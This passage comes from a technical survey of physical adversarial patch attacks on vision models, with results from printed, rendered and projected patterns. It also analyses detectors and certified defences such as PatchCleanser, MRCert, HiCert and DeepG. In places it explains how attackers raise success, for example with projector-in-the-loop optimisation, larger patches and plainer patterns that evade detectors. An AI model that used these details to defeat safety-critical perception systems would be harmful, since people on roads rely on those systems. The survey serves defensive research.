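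Rolling the camera reduced the success rate less than most other movements did. But roll is among the hardest movements for a certificate to cover, because a square panel rolled by 45 degrees only fits in an upright region of twice its area. An attacker could therefore tilt a print so that it no longer fits in the certified region, while losing little of its effect.

### How much of the effect survives printing

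In the January 2025 end-to-end study, Biton and colleagues compared the same patterns on a screen and on paper. They designed patterns for five objects (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) against two older detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They printed the patterns on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed the objects from half a metre away.

| Mean detector confidence | No pattern | Digital pattern | Printed pattern |
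|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Printing thus removed about three quarters of the average drop in confidence, but the effect varied widely between objects. With YOLOv3, the printed pattern still lowered the cup's score from 0.97 to 0.58, while the potted plant scored higher with the print (0.87) than without it (0.81). Mean confidence also doesn't measure how many objects are detected. At a threshold of 0.5, most of the objects would still have been detected even with the digital patterns.

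Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to colour reproduction and to noise between photographs. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between a digital pattern and the photograph of its print. This percentage is less striking than it sounds, because it includes differences of one grey level and most pixels change even between two photographs of an unchanged scene. The largest difference per image averaged 221 grey levels, compared with 75 between photographs of the unchanged scene, though a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could produce a value as high as 221. Their listed design settings include neither a printability score nor sampled transformations, so the loss may be smaller for an attacker who prepares a pattern for print.

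They also show how an attacker can avoid this loss. Their system projects a pattern onto the object, photographs the result, adjusts the pattern and repeats, so that the optimisation accounts for the camera, the surface and the light. In one demonstration, a detector gave a cup a confidence of 0.4 with a digital pattern and 1.0 with the same pattern printed. It missed the cup when the pattern was optimised using the projector. They repeated the attack outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. The attack requires a stationary object with a suitable surface, preferably light-coloured. A patch certificate covers projected light as well as ink, provided that no stray light from the projector changes pixels outside the region.

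The photographs in the APRICOT collection suggest a smaller loss of effectiveness once size is taken into account. Its 60 patterns are meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Braunegg and colleagues first pasted the patterns into ordinary photographs, then ran the same detectors on 1,011 pictures of the prints. The patterns designed for Faster R-CNN made that detector report the intended class in 50% of the digital images and 17% of the photographs. The rates fell from 23% to 6% for SSD and from 39% to 3% for RetinaNet.

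But much of the apparent loss from printing comes from photographers standing further back. The digital patterns filled 5 to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically filled about 2%. Among patterns that filled less than 10%, the Faster R-CNN patterns produced the intended class in 7% of the digital images and 15% of the photographs. When they filled 10 to 20%, they succeeded in 64% of the digital images and in all nine photographs, though nine is a very small sample. Small SSD and RetinaNet patterns still worked less often in photographs than in digital images.

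The drop in success after printing also depends on how success is defined. If any false detection on the pattern counts, 41% of the small Faster R-CNN prints succeeded, compared with 80% of the digital versions. In many of these detections, the detector mistook a square or round pattern for a kite, and it also mistook round ones for doughnuts. A colourful card without any adversarial design might cause some of the same errors, but the comparison didn't include one.

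### Traffic signs in realistic light

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, offer a much larger sample, at the price of using rendered patterns in place of prints. They took 14,651 traffic signs from street photographs and worked out how a sticker on each one would look. For most signs, four reference points determine the homography that places the pattern on the sign. To match the light, they replace each pixel value $P$ of the pattern by

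$$\alpha P+\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the brightness of the sign's darker parts and $\alpha$ is the difference between its brighter and darker parts. A pattern on a shaded sign therefore comes out dull. For the shaded print described above, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ would be about 0.41 and $\beta$ about 0.10.

To check this rendering, they photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed pattern, for a total of 44 pairs. They then rendered the pattern onto each photo that lacked it and compared the result with the photo of the printed pattern. Using the full perspective cut the error in the pattern's corner positions by a third compared with only shifting and scaling it. The pixel values were still off by about 0.11 of the full range, or 28 grey levels. This comparison doesn't measure how well the attack works.

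In the main experiment, the attacker designs one pattern for each class of sign from five photographs. A 10-by-10-inch pattern raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points: from 4.3% to 15.4% with Faster R-CNN, from 18.5% to 33.7% with YOLOF, and from 14.1% to 32.0% with DINO. Two 10-by-20-inch patterns on the same sign raised it to between 50% and 73%. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed, but this depends heavily on how large a patch the attacker is willing to use.

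Earlier studies often tested patterns on a clean drawing of a sign pasted over varied backgrounds. To compare the two approaches, Hingun and colleagues grouped the signs into 11 broader classes and counted how often the 10-inch pattern defeated a detector that had found the unpatched sign. With Faster R-CNN, the rate was 73% for drawn signs and 39% for real ones. With YOLOF it was 89% and 39%, and with DINO 57% and 28%. Nor did the drawn signs reliably predict which classes would be easiest to attack in real photographs. (For this version of the benchmark, the text of the paper puts the rise in missed signs at 8 to 12 points, but its results table implies 23 to 32.)

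Lighting explains much of the difference. Without the brightness adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points with YOLOF and by 14 with Faster R-CNN. Replacing perspective with a simpler transformation changed the results less. For a certificate, perspective matters more than lighting because perspective, unlike dim light, can push the pattern outside the region the certificate covers.

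### Distance and angle in real photographs

Yuan and Zhang also tested actual prints. They attached one pattern to each of seven objects, including three traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 pictures per scene. By default, their patterns cover 20% of the object. The attack succeeded if a vision transformer returned the attacker's chosen label, which happened in 45.3% of the pictures. The table compares this rate with predictions from a flat overlay, in which software warps the pattern to match the view and pastes it into the image, and from a reconstruction, in which the pattern is part of the three-dimensional scene.

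| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs (%) | Flat overlay (%) | Reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
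| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |

For close, oblique views, the overlay predicted that 60% of the attacks would succeed, but almost none did. Beyond 3 m, it predicted too few successes. A digital test can therefore either overstate or understate the danger of a printed pattern. The reconstruction's overall success rate of 46.0% agrees closely with the photographs, as Yuan and Zhang stress, but partly because its errors cancel out. Beyond 3 m, it overstates success by 15 to 17 points.

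The table also shows no angle beyond which the attack reliably fails. Prints seen at more than 45 degrees failed almost completely from under a metre but succeeded in two thirds of the pictures from 1 to 3 m. The rows may contain different mixtures of the seven scenes, which would make them hard to compare. When an attack failed in this test, the classifier may still have returned a wrong label other than the attacker's target, whereas a patch certificate guarantees the correct label. The experiment also did not vary the lighting, the factor that mattered most for the rendered traffic signs.

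In November 2025, Bagley and colleagues proposed a protocol that holds more of these conditions fixed. They placed a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled light. A screen can show one pattern after another in the same position, so differences in printing, pose or placement cannot distort the comparison. They recorded the detector's highest score in each frame at distances from 2 to 9 m, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. They used a black screen and a screen with random noise as controls, because covering any part of a person makes the person somewhat harder to detect.

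The patterns generally weakened with distance, but with large, unexplained spikes. They tended to work best when the cut-out faced the camera, though some still had an effect at extreme angles. With real people who moved and turned, the patterns failed in most cases. The protocol uses a screen, which emits its own light and can show colours that ink cannot, so it measures the effects of distance and angle but not the losses from printing.

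### Detectors that the attacker has not seen

Most of these experiments let the attacker design the pattern with full access to the model. A real attacker may have to use a pattern made for a different model. In digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, patterns made for YOLOv2 reduced the average precision of the smallest YOLOv5 model to about 27% and 34%, but the largest model's stayed at 78%. They also tried other detectors in the physical set-up, and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". In the APRICOT photographs, patterns designed for Faster R-CNN never made SSD predict the intended class, and made RetinaNet do so in 5% of the pictures.

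*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes more optimistic claims for the attacker. Its method, AdvAD, optimises one pattern against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector during optimisation. On digital images from COCO, the pattern lowered the average precision of SSD, a detector not used in the design, to 32%. A plain white patch lowered it only to 52%, so most of the damage comes from the design rather than from covering the object. The paper also describes high success rates in print and in real scenes, but it supports this with example pictures and does not report how many photographs the researchers took or how often the attack failed. The examples show that such transfer can happen, but they give no success rate to compare with the weak results of the other two studies.

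### Defences tested on photographs

If printed patterns are usually bold and colourful, a defence might look for them. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector on digitally pasted adversarial patterns and tested it on the APRICOT photographs. It found 98.1% of the printed patterns, with an average precision of 94.3%. A second detector, trained on squares and discs of random noise, did almost as well, at 97.9% and 93.6%. Both seem to have learned to detect conspicuous colour and texture, so an attacker who knows this can design a plainer pattern.

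The defence *PAD* (2024) needs no examples of adversarial patterns. It marks areas that share little information with their surroundings or react differently when the image is compressed again, then fills them with black. The compression clue is weaker for a print, because the camera records and compresses the print along with the rest of the scene. On APRICOT's development set of 138 photographs, the defence reduced the rate of successful attacks to 2.27%, or about three pictures. This is a good result, but there were few successful attacks to prevent, since only about 11% of the photographs in the whole collection had produced the intended class with Faster R-CNN. *PAD* therefore adds 1,100 images in which the attack worked comparatively well, selected from footage of nine printed patterns in five scenes. This selection provides a harder test for comparing defences, but it cannot show how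 often an attack would succeed in normal use.

The ICCV 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* varied the conditions more evenly in its physical tests. It tested 30 patterns at distances of up to 9 m, at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and at five light levels, using 540 frames captured with a phone. Average precision under attack rose from about 60% to 85% as distance increased. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of a frontal view, where scores were 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks, perhaps because it washed out the prints.

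PAD was among the best defences on digital images, but several others outperformed it on the photographs because it tended to mistake people for adversarial patterns and black them out. A test that counted only successful attacks on an undefended model would not have revealed this error.

Physical tests of certified defences seem to be much rarer. The benchmark's scores for its two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, come from digitally pasted patterns. The comparison of ObjectSeeker with *PAD* also used digitally pasted patterns, and ObjectSeeker often did worse than no defence. Against one natural-looking pattern, for example, YOLOv3's average precision was 64.9% without a defence and 29.3% with ObjectSeeker. This does not contradict the certificate, which covers a single region, because the attack put a pattern on almost every visible person. Certificates that cover one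 compact region generally don't apply to a pattern spread over many places, like the one He, Ma and colleagues tested physically in *DorPatch*. The robot-arm trials by Lu and colleagues come closer to physically testing a certificate within its own assumptions.

### What a physical test can establish

The success rate of an attack in a test is a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, because another pattern may do better. For example, Hingun and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN on patched signs. One pattern per sign class defeated it on 5.1% of the signs, but a separate pattern for each sign raised this to 16.0%.

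If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 540 frames, that limit is 0.6%. But frames that show the same pattern are not independent, and counting the 30 patterns as the attempts raises the limit to 10%. Either limit applies only to patterns and conditions like those in the test, and an attacker can look for unusual ones.

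Tests on prints are better suited to exposing a false assumption. When a photograph belongs to the attack set of a certified reference image, a correctly built defence cannot give a wrong answer. One wrong answer would therefore prove that the region was too small, that pixels outside it had changed or that the software had a fault. A right answer is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since a weak print might have failed to fool the defence anyway. Fixing the camera's settings, averaging many photographs with and without the pattern, and comparing the pixels directly would be a more sensitive way to detect changes spreading outside the region.

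A certificate also does not apply to a patch larger than the size it covers, even if printing has weakened the pattern. PatchCleanser's proof for 32-pixel patches fails for a 33-pixel patch whether the print is faded or perfect. The 10-inch pattern in the traffic-sign experiments, placed on a 36-inch stop sign in a crop that spans 42 inches, covers 5.7% of the image. This is more than twice the 2.4% for which Saxena and colleagues certified their classifier, so their certificates would not apply, however rarely the pattern succeeds.

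A printer's limited range of colours could help a defender who uses the interval method of Chiang and colleagues, because the method's bounds would be tighter if each pixel in the patch ranged only from, say, 25 to 130. The defender would then have to prove that no print could leave that range in any light, even with glossy or fluorescent ink, and would have no guarantee against an attacker who uses a screen or a projector. Voting and masking would gain nothing from the printer's limits, because their proofs don't use the patch's colours.

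## Which unpatched image a certificate refers to

A patch certificate holds for one reference image, the picture without the pattern. If dusk falls, rain starts or the camera moves 10 degrees, most pixel values change, and the new picture needs its own certificate. The new picture may fail certification. PatchCleanser's check, for example, fails if the network mislabels even one of 666 masked copies.

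### Light, weather and distance

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how much certificates weaken when light and weather change. They used randomised smoothing, which guarantees the same answer for all changes to the image up to a certain total size, the certified radius. They used software to alter the CIFAR-10 test images in 15 ways, each at five strengths. Fog, frost, snow and shifts in brightness or contrast cut the average radius by up to 54%, while noise and JPEG compression reduced it less. Other networks, trained for robustness without certificates, still classified the altered images well, so the difficulty of the images does not fully explain the drop. Sun and colleagues did not test patch certificates, so the 54% figure does not apply to them, but it is a reason not to assume that an object certified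 in clear weather is also certified in fog.

*PatchCensor* tests how object size affects patch certificates by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 20 pixels across, padding them back to full size and certifying retrained networks against the same 5 by 5 patch. Certified accuracy fell from 51.9% to 1.0% for the voting defence of Levine and Feizi and from 53.2% to 10.8% for PatchGuard, although both still classified more than two thirds of the small pictures correctly. This test is harsher than moving a camera away from a real sign, because the pattern then shrinks along with the sign. But a defender who certifies one fixed region size at every distance faces the same difficulty.

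### Ten views of one object

Suppose a defender photographs a parked lorry with no pattern on it from ten positions along a road, and eight of the photographs pass the certificate's check. For each of those eight, the defender can claim that no pattern that altered only pixels inside an allowed region would have changed the model's answer. The certificate doesn't establish whether such a pattern would have changed the answer for the other two.

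Every vehicle that drives past goes through the two uncertified positions, and an attacker can design the print for those views, so the defender can't claim that the lorry is protected with a probability of 80%. The eight certificates also don't cover the same ten positions at dusk, or the positions in between, which need a proof over a range of poses.

Benchmark figures have the same limitation. Imagine 100 objects, each photographed from ten positions, and a certified accuracy of 80% over the 1,000 photographs. Perhaps 80 objects are certified in all ten views and 20 in none. Or perhaps every object is certified in eight views, and not a single one throughout. In general, if there are $n$ views of each object and a share $c$ of all photographs is certified, the share $q$ of objects certified in every view satisfies

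$$\max\{0,\;1-n(1-c)\}\;\le\;q\;\le\;c.$$

With ten views, certified accuracy must reach 95% before it guarantees that even half the objects are certified throughout.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of object. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, certify networks that label every pixel of an image. Their certified recall for a class such as "road" is the fraction of that class's pixels, across the whole dataset, that are certified. Against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, certified recall averaged 41.3% over classes that usually fill more than a fifth of the image, but 13.0% over all 150 classes.

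*PatchCensor* interprets certified accuracy as the probability that the answer for an image drawn from a given distribution is correct and robust. It adds the condition that images in use must resemble the test images. This interpretation is reasonable for a photograph picked at random, but successive pictures of one lorry are not random draws, and the attacker chooses which object to put the pattern on.

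### Certifying the received image

In use, the system has only the received image, which may or may not contain a pattern, and nobody has the reference image. A certificate can still say something about the reference image, because being one patch apart is a symmetric relation. If the received image $\hat x$ differs from the reference image $x$ only inside one allowed region, an attacker who started from $\hat x$ could produce $x$ by painting the blank panel back in:

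$$\hat x\in\mathcal{A}_R(x)\;\Longrightarrow\;x\in\mathcal{A}_R(\hat x).$$

If the defended model $F$ gives the same answer for every image in $\mathcal{A}_R(\hat x)$, then $F(\hat x)=F(x)$, and the pattern, if there is one, has not changed the answer. This certificate suits changing weather because the received image and its reference image show the same dusk or rain. It does not prove that the answer is right, since it can also hold when the model would have given the same wrong answer without a pattern.

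The segmentation method of Yatsura and colleagues shows how such a check can work. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies, each showing every fifth column. An inpainting model fills in the missing parts of each copy, and the network then labels its pixels. A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it can alter at most two of the five results. If all five give a pixel the same label in the received image, at least three would give it that label in the reference image, so the majority vote would be the same.

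An attack can make this check harder to pass. In the earlier voting example, with 19-column bands and a 32-pixel patch, the received image needs a lead of 100 votes out of 224. The attack may already have reduced the lead by 100 so, ties aside, a reference image with a lead of 200 always passes, however the attacker patches it. Such an image is round-trip certified, meaning every patched version of it gets the right label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues found that a recent voting defence, tested on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, certified 41.2% of the images in the ordinary sense but round-trip certified only 12.1%.

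### Why two masks are not enough

Masking defences usually certify more images than voting does, but their standard check fails on images that a pattern has already changed. Since nobody knows the true label of a received image, the check compares the labels under every pair of masks with the network's answer on the unmasked image. Suppose a reference image passes with the label "stop sign", and a pattern then changes the unmasked answer to "speed limit". The network's answer is still "stop sign" under the mask that hides the pattern, so the two answers disagree and the check fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens every time a pattern changes the network's answer on a certified image. PatchCleanser still returns "stop sign", but the system has no certificate that the label is safe to use.

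Their proof relies on the comparison with the unmasked answer. In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) state PatchCleanser's condition without this comparison, requiring only that all the masked copies agree on some label. An attacked image could pass this version only if the pattern leaves every masked copy's label unchanged, including the many copies in which the pattern is fully visible. That seems unlikely for a pattern strong enough to change the unmasked answer.

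A received image may already contain one pattern, and the images one patch away from it may contain a second. MRCert, the masking defence of Zhou and colleagues, therefore uses up to four masks at once. It finds its answer as follows:

1. If the network gives the unmasked answer under every pair of masks, MRCert returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose copy keeps its label whichever two further masks it adds, and returns that label.
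3. If there is none, it looks for two masks whose joint copy keeps its label under any two further masks. If that fails too, it returns the unmasked answer.

The certificate also requires an answer from step 1 to stay the same under every choice of three masks. For an answer from step 2, it requires a mask $M$ such that the copy masked with $M$ keeps its label $L$ under any three further masks.

The case of step 2 shows why this is sound. Suppose an image differs from the received one only inside a single allowed region, and let $N$ be a mask that hides this region. With both $M$ and $N$ in place, the two images are identical, so the label is $L$, and it stays $L$ under any two further masks. The test in each step includes at least one copy masked by both $M$ and $N$, so no step can return a label other than $L$. The search also succeeds by step 3 at the latest, with $M$ and $N$ themselves.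 MRCert therefore returns $L$ for every image one patch away from the received one, including the unseen reference image.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by digitally inserting patterns of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image, into 500 ImageNet photographs. The patterns fooled the undefended network on 427 photographs. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 150 of these, an adversarial certified accuracy of 35.1%. PatchCURE certified none of them, as expected from the proof. Over all 500 photographs, however, PatchCURE returned the correct label slightly more often than MRCert (67.6% against 62.4%). Patterns of 32 by 32 pixels fooled the network every time, and MRCert certified 24.8%.

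The 35.1% describes one attack, which was designed to fool the network and not to prevent certification. Round-trip certified accuracy covers all possible patterns. It was 38.7% for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel ones. (The 38.7% can exceed the 35.1% because it is a share of all images, including easy ones on which the attack would have failed.)

The extra masks lower certified accuracy and slow certification. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy is 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

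### Warnings instead of answers

An attack detector has an easier task because it only has to raise an alarm when the answer is wrong. The usual masking detector warns if the label under any single mask differs from the unmasked answer. Its guarantee covers reference images that the network labels correctly under each of these masks, because the copy that hides the pattern then gets the correct label, which differs from any wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a case this guarantee doesn't cover. A network labels a 50 km/h sign correctly, but under some masks it labels the sign 100. If an attacker puts the pattern where one of those masks hides it, the network may answer 100 with or without a mask, so the detector gives no warning.

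HiCert, their method from December 2025, warns if any masked copy disagrees with the unmasked answer, or agrees with it but has a confidence below a threshold $\tau$. It certifies a reference image if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below $\tau$. The mask that hides the pattern gives the same copy as before the attack. If the attack causes a wrong answer, HiCert warns because that copy either has the correct label, and so disagrees with the answer, or has a wrong label with a confidence below $\tau$. This holds even if the network misclassifies the scene without a pattern.

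On ImageNet, with 32-pixel patches and $\tau=0.8$, HiCert raised certified accuracy from 69.3% to 82.0%, just below the network's ordinary accuracy of 82.5%. But the false alarm rate on correctly classified, unpatched images rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. A driving system that handed over control at each warning would do so for almost half of these images.

HiCert's certificate still applies to the reference image and requires that image's true label. If HiCert raises no warning on a received image, that proves only that the network would give the same label, with at least 0.8 confidence, to the reference image with some part hidden. Whether that label is correct depends on whether the reference image was certifiable, which nobody can check on the road.

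### The assumption and a real camera

Like Yatsura and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues assume that every received image is either clean or differs from a clean one only inside an allowed region. HiCert's guarantee depends on the same assumption. The assumption held automatically in their experiments because they inserted the patterns digitally. With a real camera, changes outside the pattern's footprint can violate it.

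Blur and compression enlarge the region the certificate must cover. For the camera in the earlier example, a 32-pixel patch needed a region 51 or 66 pixels wide, depending on whether compression came before or after resizing. By the same calculation, a 16-pixel patch needs 35 or 50. MRCert's round-trip condition is the same as PatchCURE's condition for two patches, and Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certifies no image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. With this camera, the 32-pixel patch would therefore have no round-trip guarantee on any image. The 16-pixel patch would have one only if compression came before resizing, and for fewer than the 15.6% of images certified at 32 pixels.

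Automatic exposure causes a different problem, because a pattern can change pixels outside its own region. In the earlier example, a nearly black pattern on a white panel 2 m away raised a mid-grey pixel elsewhere from level 118 to 129. The received image is then one patch away from a picture of the blank panel in brighter surroundings, which the camera would never have taken, rather than from its reference image. The certificate proves that the model gives the same answer for the received image as for that brighter picture. The model would probably give the same answer for the true reference image too, but this needs a separate proof. A mixed certificate, which allows small changes outside the region, could in principle provide it. With PatchCleanser's standard 36 masks, however, checking every choice of up to four masks means 66,711 masked copies instead of 666, and each copy would need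 a proof instead of a single run of the network.

We also cannot tell from the received image whether a pattern was small enough. Suppose someone covers a stop sign with a full-size print of a speed-limit sign. The camera takes an ordinary picture of a speed-limit sign, and MRCert may well certify "speed limit". The certificate is valid for all images that differ from this picture by one patch, but the picture of the uncovered stop sign differs by more than that. The limit on the pattern's size has to come from outside the image, for instance from a map that records which sign stands there.

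## Certificates for camera movement and other geometric transformations

A camera on a vehicle passes through too many views to certify one at a time. A geometric certificate proves that the model's answer stays the same over a continuous range of one or more movement parameters, such as every yaw angle (a turn to the left or right) between 0 and 5 degrees. The certificates described here assume that the scene contains no adversarial pattern.

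### How a pixel's value changes as the camera turns

Most methods start from one photograph and warp it. When the camera turns, each pixel shows a different point of the scene, so a program traces the pixel back to the place in the original photograph that shows the same point. For a pixel at $(u,v)$ and a yaw angle $\psi$, Durand and colleagues give this place as

$$u_0=x_c+f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi},\qquad v_0=y_c+f\,\frac{v-y_c}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi},$$

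where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(x_c,y_c)$ the image centre. As $\psi$ grows, the place moves along a path through the photograph. For the pixel at the image centre the path is $f\tan\psi$ long. With the example camera's focal length of 1,200 pixels, a turn of 1 degree carries it across 21 pixels, and on a traffic sign it might cross a black border, some white background and part of a digit on the way.

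The path mostly runs between pixels, so the program interpolates. If the place lies a fraction $a$ of the way from one pixel column to the next and a fraction $b$ of the way from one row to the next, bilinear interpolation gives the value

$$G=(1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00}+a(1-b)\,p_{10}+(1-a)\,b\,p_{01}+ab\,p_{11},$$

a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Plotted against the angle, $G$ is a continuous curve with a kink wherever the path enters a new group of four pixels.

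A network verifier cannot work with thousands of such curves directly, so it needs simple bounds on them. The simplest is an interval for each pixel, from the lowest to the highest value that it takes over the range. Intervals lose the fact that a single angle determines all the pixels together. Suppose that one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 during the turn while its neighbour darkens from 1 to 0. Their sum is always 1, but the two intervals allow any sum from 0 to 2, and the verifier has to consider images that no camera angle produces. Linear bounds keep the connection. With $\kappa$ for the movement parameter, they have the form

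$$\underline{w}\,\kappa+\underline{b}\;\le\;G(\kappa)\;\le\;\overline{w}\,\kappa+\overline{b},$$

and since the bounds for every pixel refer to the same $\kappa$, the verifier can work out that the sum of those two pixels stays at 1.

### DeepG and the step from samples to proof

DeepG (Balunović and colleagues, 2019) made such linear bounds tight enough to be useful. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For each pixel, DeepG samples some parameter values, computes the pixel's value at each, and finds the line below all the samples that has the smallest average gap to them. This line is not yet guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the pixel's value may dip below it between samples.

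To rule that out, DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.4 per degree, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the range is 1 degree wide. If DeepG computes the gap only at the middle of the range, the gap at either end could be up to 0.2 smaller. If it cuts the range into 100 equal parts and checks the middle of each, every angle is within 0.005 degrees of a checked one, and the uncertainty is only 0.002, or half a grey level. DeepG then lowers the line by enough to cover the worst case, so the bound holds at every angle. It finds the upper line in the same way.

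A verifier then takes the two lines for every pixel, bounds each label's score, and compares the bounds, as in the interval method of Chiang and colleagues. An attacker can use the same tools. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that an adversarial example keeps working over a range of geometric transformations.

A straight line fits a short piece of curve much better than a long one, so verifiers cut the range into pieces and prove each one separately. Cohen and colleagues report results for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on 100 images from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. DeepG certified 86 of the images when they cut the range into 6-degree pieces, and 98 when they cut it into 1-degree pieces. Those 98 were all the images that the network had classified correctly to begin with.

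DeepG took 211 seconds per image to compute the proofs. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, finds equivalent bounds with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels in parallel. It certified the same 98 images in 0.4 seconds each. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, Super-DeepG cut the time from about 40 minutes per image to under 8 seconds, and both methods certified 65% of the images. Part of this speed-up comes from the graphics card, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

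### Two lines instead of one

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, tighten the bounds without cutting the range. They place several lines below the curve and use whichever is highest at each point:

$$\max_{j}\{\underline{w}_j\,\kappa+\underline{b}_j\}\;\le\;G(\kappa)\;\le\;\min_{j}\{\overline{w}_j\,\kappa+\overline{b}_j\}.$$

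Two lines on each side let the bounds follow a curve that bends once. They help less with a curve that rises and falls many times, because the region between the bounds must be convex.

On a small convolutional network and 50 MNIST images, the second line raised the share of verified images from 20% to 48% for rotations of 10 degrees and from 0% to 32% for small shifts. The verifier also reported more counterexamples on another network, though these need not be real. On a third network, it reported counterexamples to shear for 80% of the images with single lines, yet verified 26% with double lines. If both figures refer to the same 50 images, at least three images had a counterexample that lay inside the loose single-line bounds but that no actual shear could produce.

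For wider ranges, cutting the range into smaller pieces worked better. On the 30-degree rotation test, with the range in ten pieces, Batten and colleagues report 87.8% for DeepG, 90.8% for single lines with a stronger verifier, and 92.9% for double lines, so the verifier contributed more than the second line. Super-DeepG certified all correctly classified images with single lines and 60 pieces, in about a seventieth of the time.

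Cutting the range into pieces works well when only one number varies. A camera's pose has six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and cutting each range into ten pieces would make a million boxes of poses. At its fastest setting, Super-DeepG took about a tenth of a second per piece on CIFAR-10. A million proofs at that rate would take 26 hours for one image, and six-dimensional bounds would probably take longer to compute than one-dimensional ones.

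### Adding perspective

All these tests used rotation, scaling, shear and shifts within the image plane. Turning the camera sideways or driving it forward also changes the perspective. In May 2026 Durand and colleagues extended the method of Batten and colleagues to homographies, the maps that relate two views of a flat surface. The new difficulty is the division in the formulas above. When $f\cos\psi=(u-x_c)\sin\psi$, the pixel's line of sight is at right angles to the original viewing direction, the denominator is zero and the path goes to infinity. In their tests this happens only at 72 degrees of yaw or more, well outside the ranges they certify.

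For each pixel, the algorithm finds a lower bound as follows:

1. It cuts the parameter range into a few parts, samples the pixel's value in each part, and fits a line below the samples.
2. It computes an upper limit $L$ on how fast the violation $J$, the height of the lines above the true value, can change. $L$ is at most the slope of the steepest line plus the speed of the path times the steepness of the photograph around it. For yaw, the greatest speed occurs at one of a few candidate angles, which the algorithm compares.
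3. It looks for the largest violation. Between two neighbouring parameter values $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$, the violation cannot exceed

$$\frac{J(\kappa_0)+J(\kappa_1)}{2}+\frac{L}{2}\,|\kappa_1-\kappa_0|,$$

the height at which two slopes of steepness $L$, drawn upwards from both ends, would meet. If this ceiling is no more than $\varepsilon$ above the largest violation found so far, the algorithm drops the interval. Otherwise it splits the interval and tries again.

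4. It lowers the lines by the largest violation found plus $\varepsilon$, after which they are a valid bound. Durand and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels.

The upper bound works the same way. The bounds for all pixels then go to VENUS, a verifier that searches until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Durand and colleagues also removed a half-pixel error in the earlier program's gradients and added candidates for the Lipschitz constant that the program had left out. Such errors can make a certificate false, because if the constant is too small, the bounds may exclude values that a pixel can take. The new program also computes the bounds for an image faster, taking 99 seconds instead of 910 for 5-degree rotations on CIFAR-10.

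### What the homography method certified

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections. The table shows the percentage of images for which the answer was correct and provably stayed the same.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down), 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
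| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The zeros for traffic signs mean that the verifier certified none of the signs, not that a small camera movement would fool the network on every one. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of what should be 600 cases. In others, it may have found a counterexample that lies inside the bounds but that no real movement produces. Still, a poor result was likely, because these networks were already known to be fragile under small changes to individual pixels. The verifier took almost an hour and a half per image on average.

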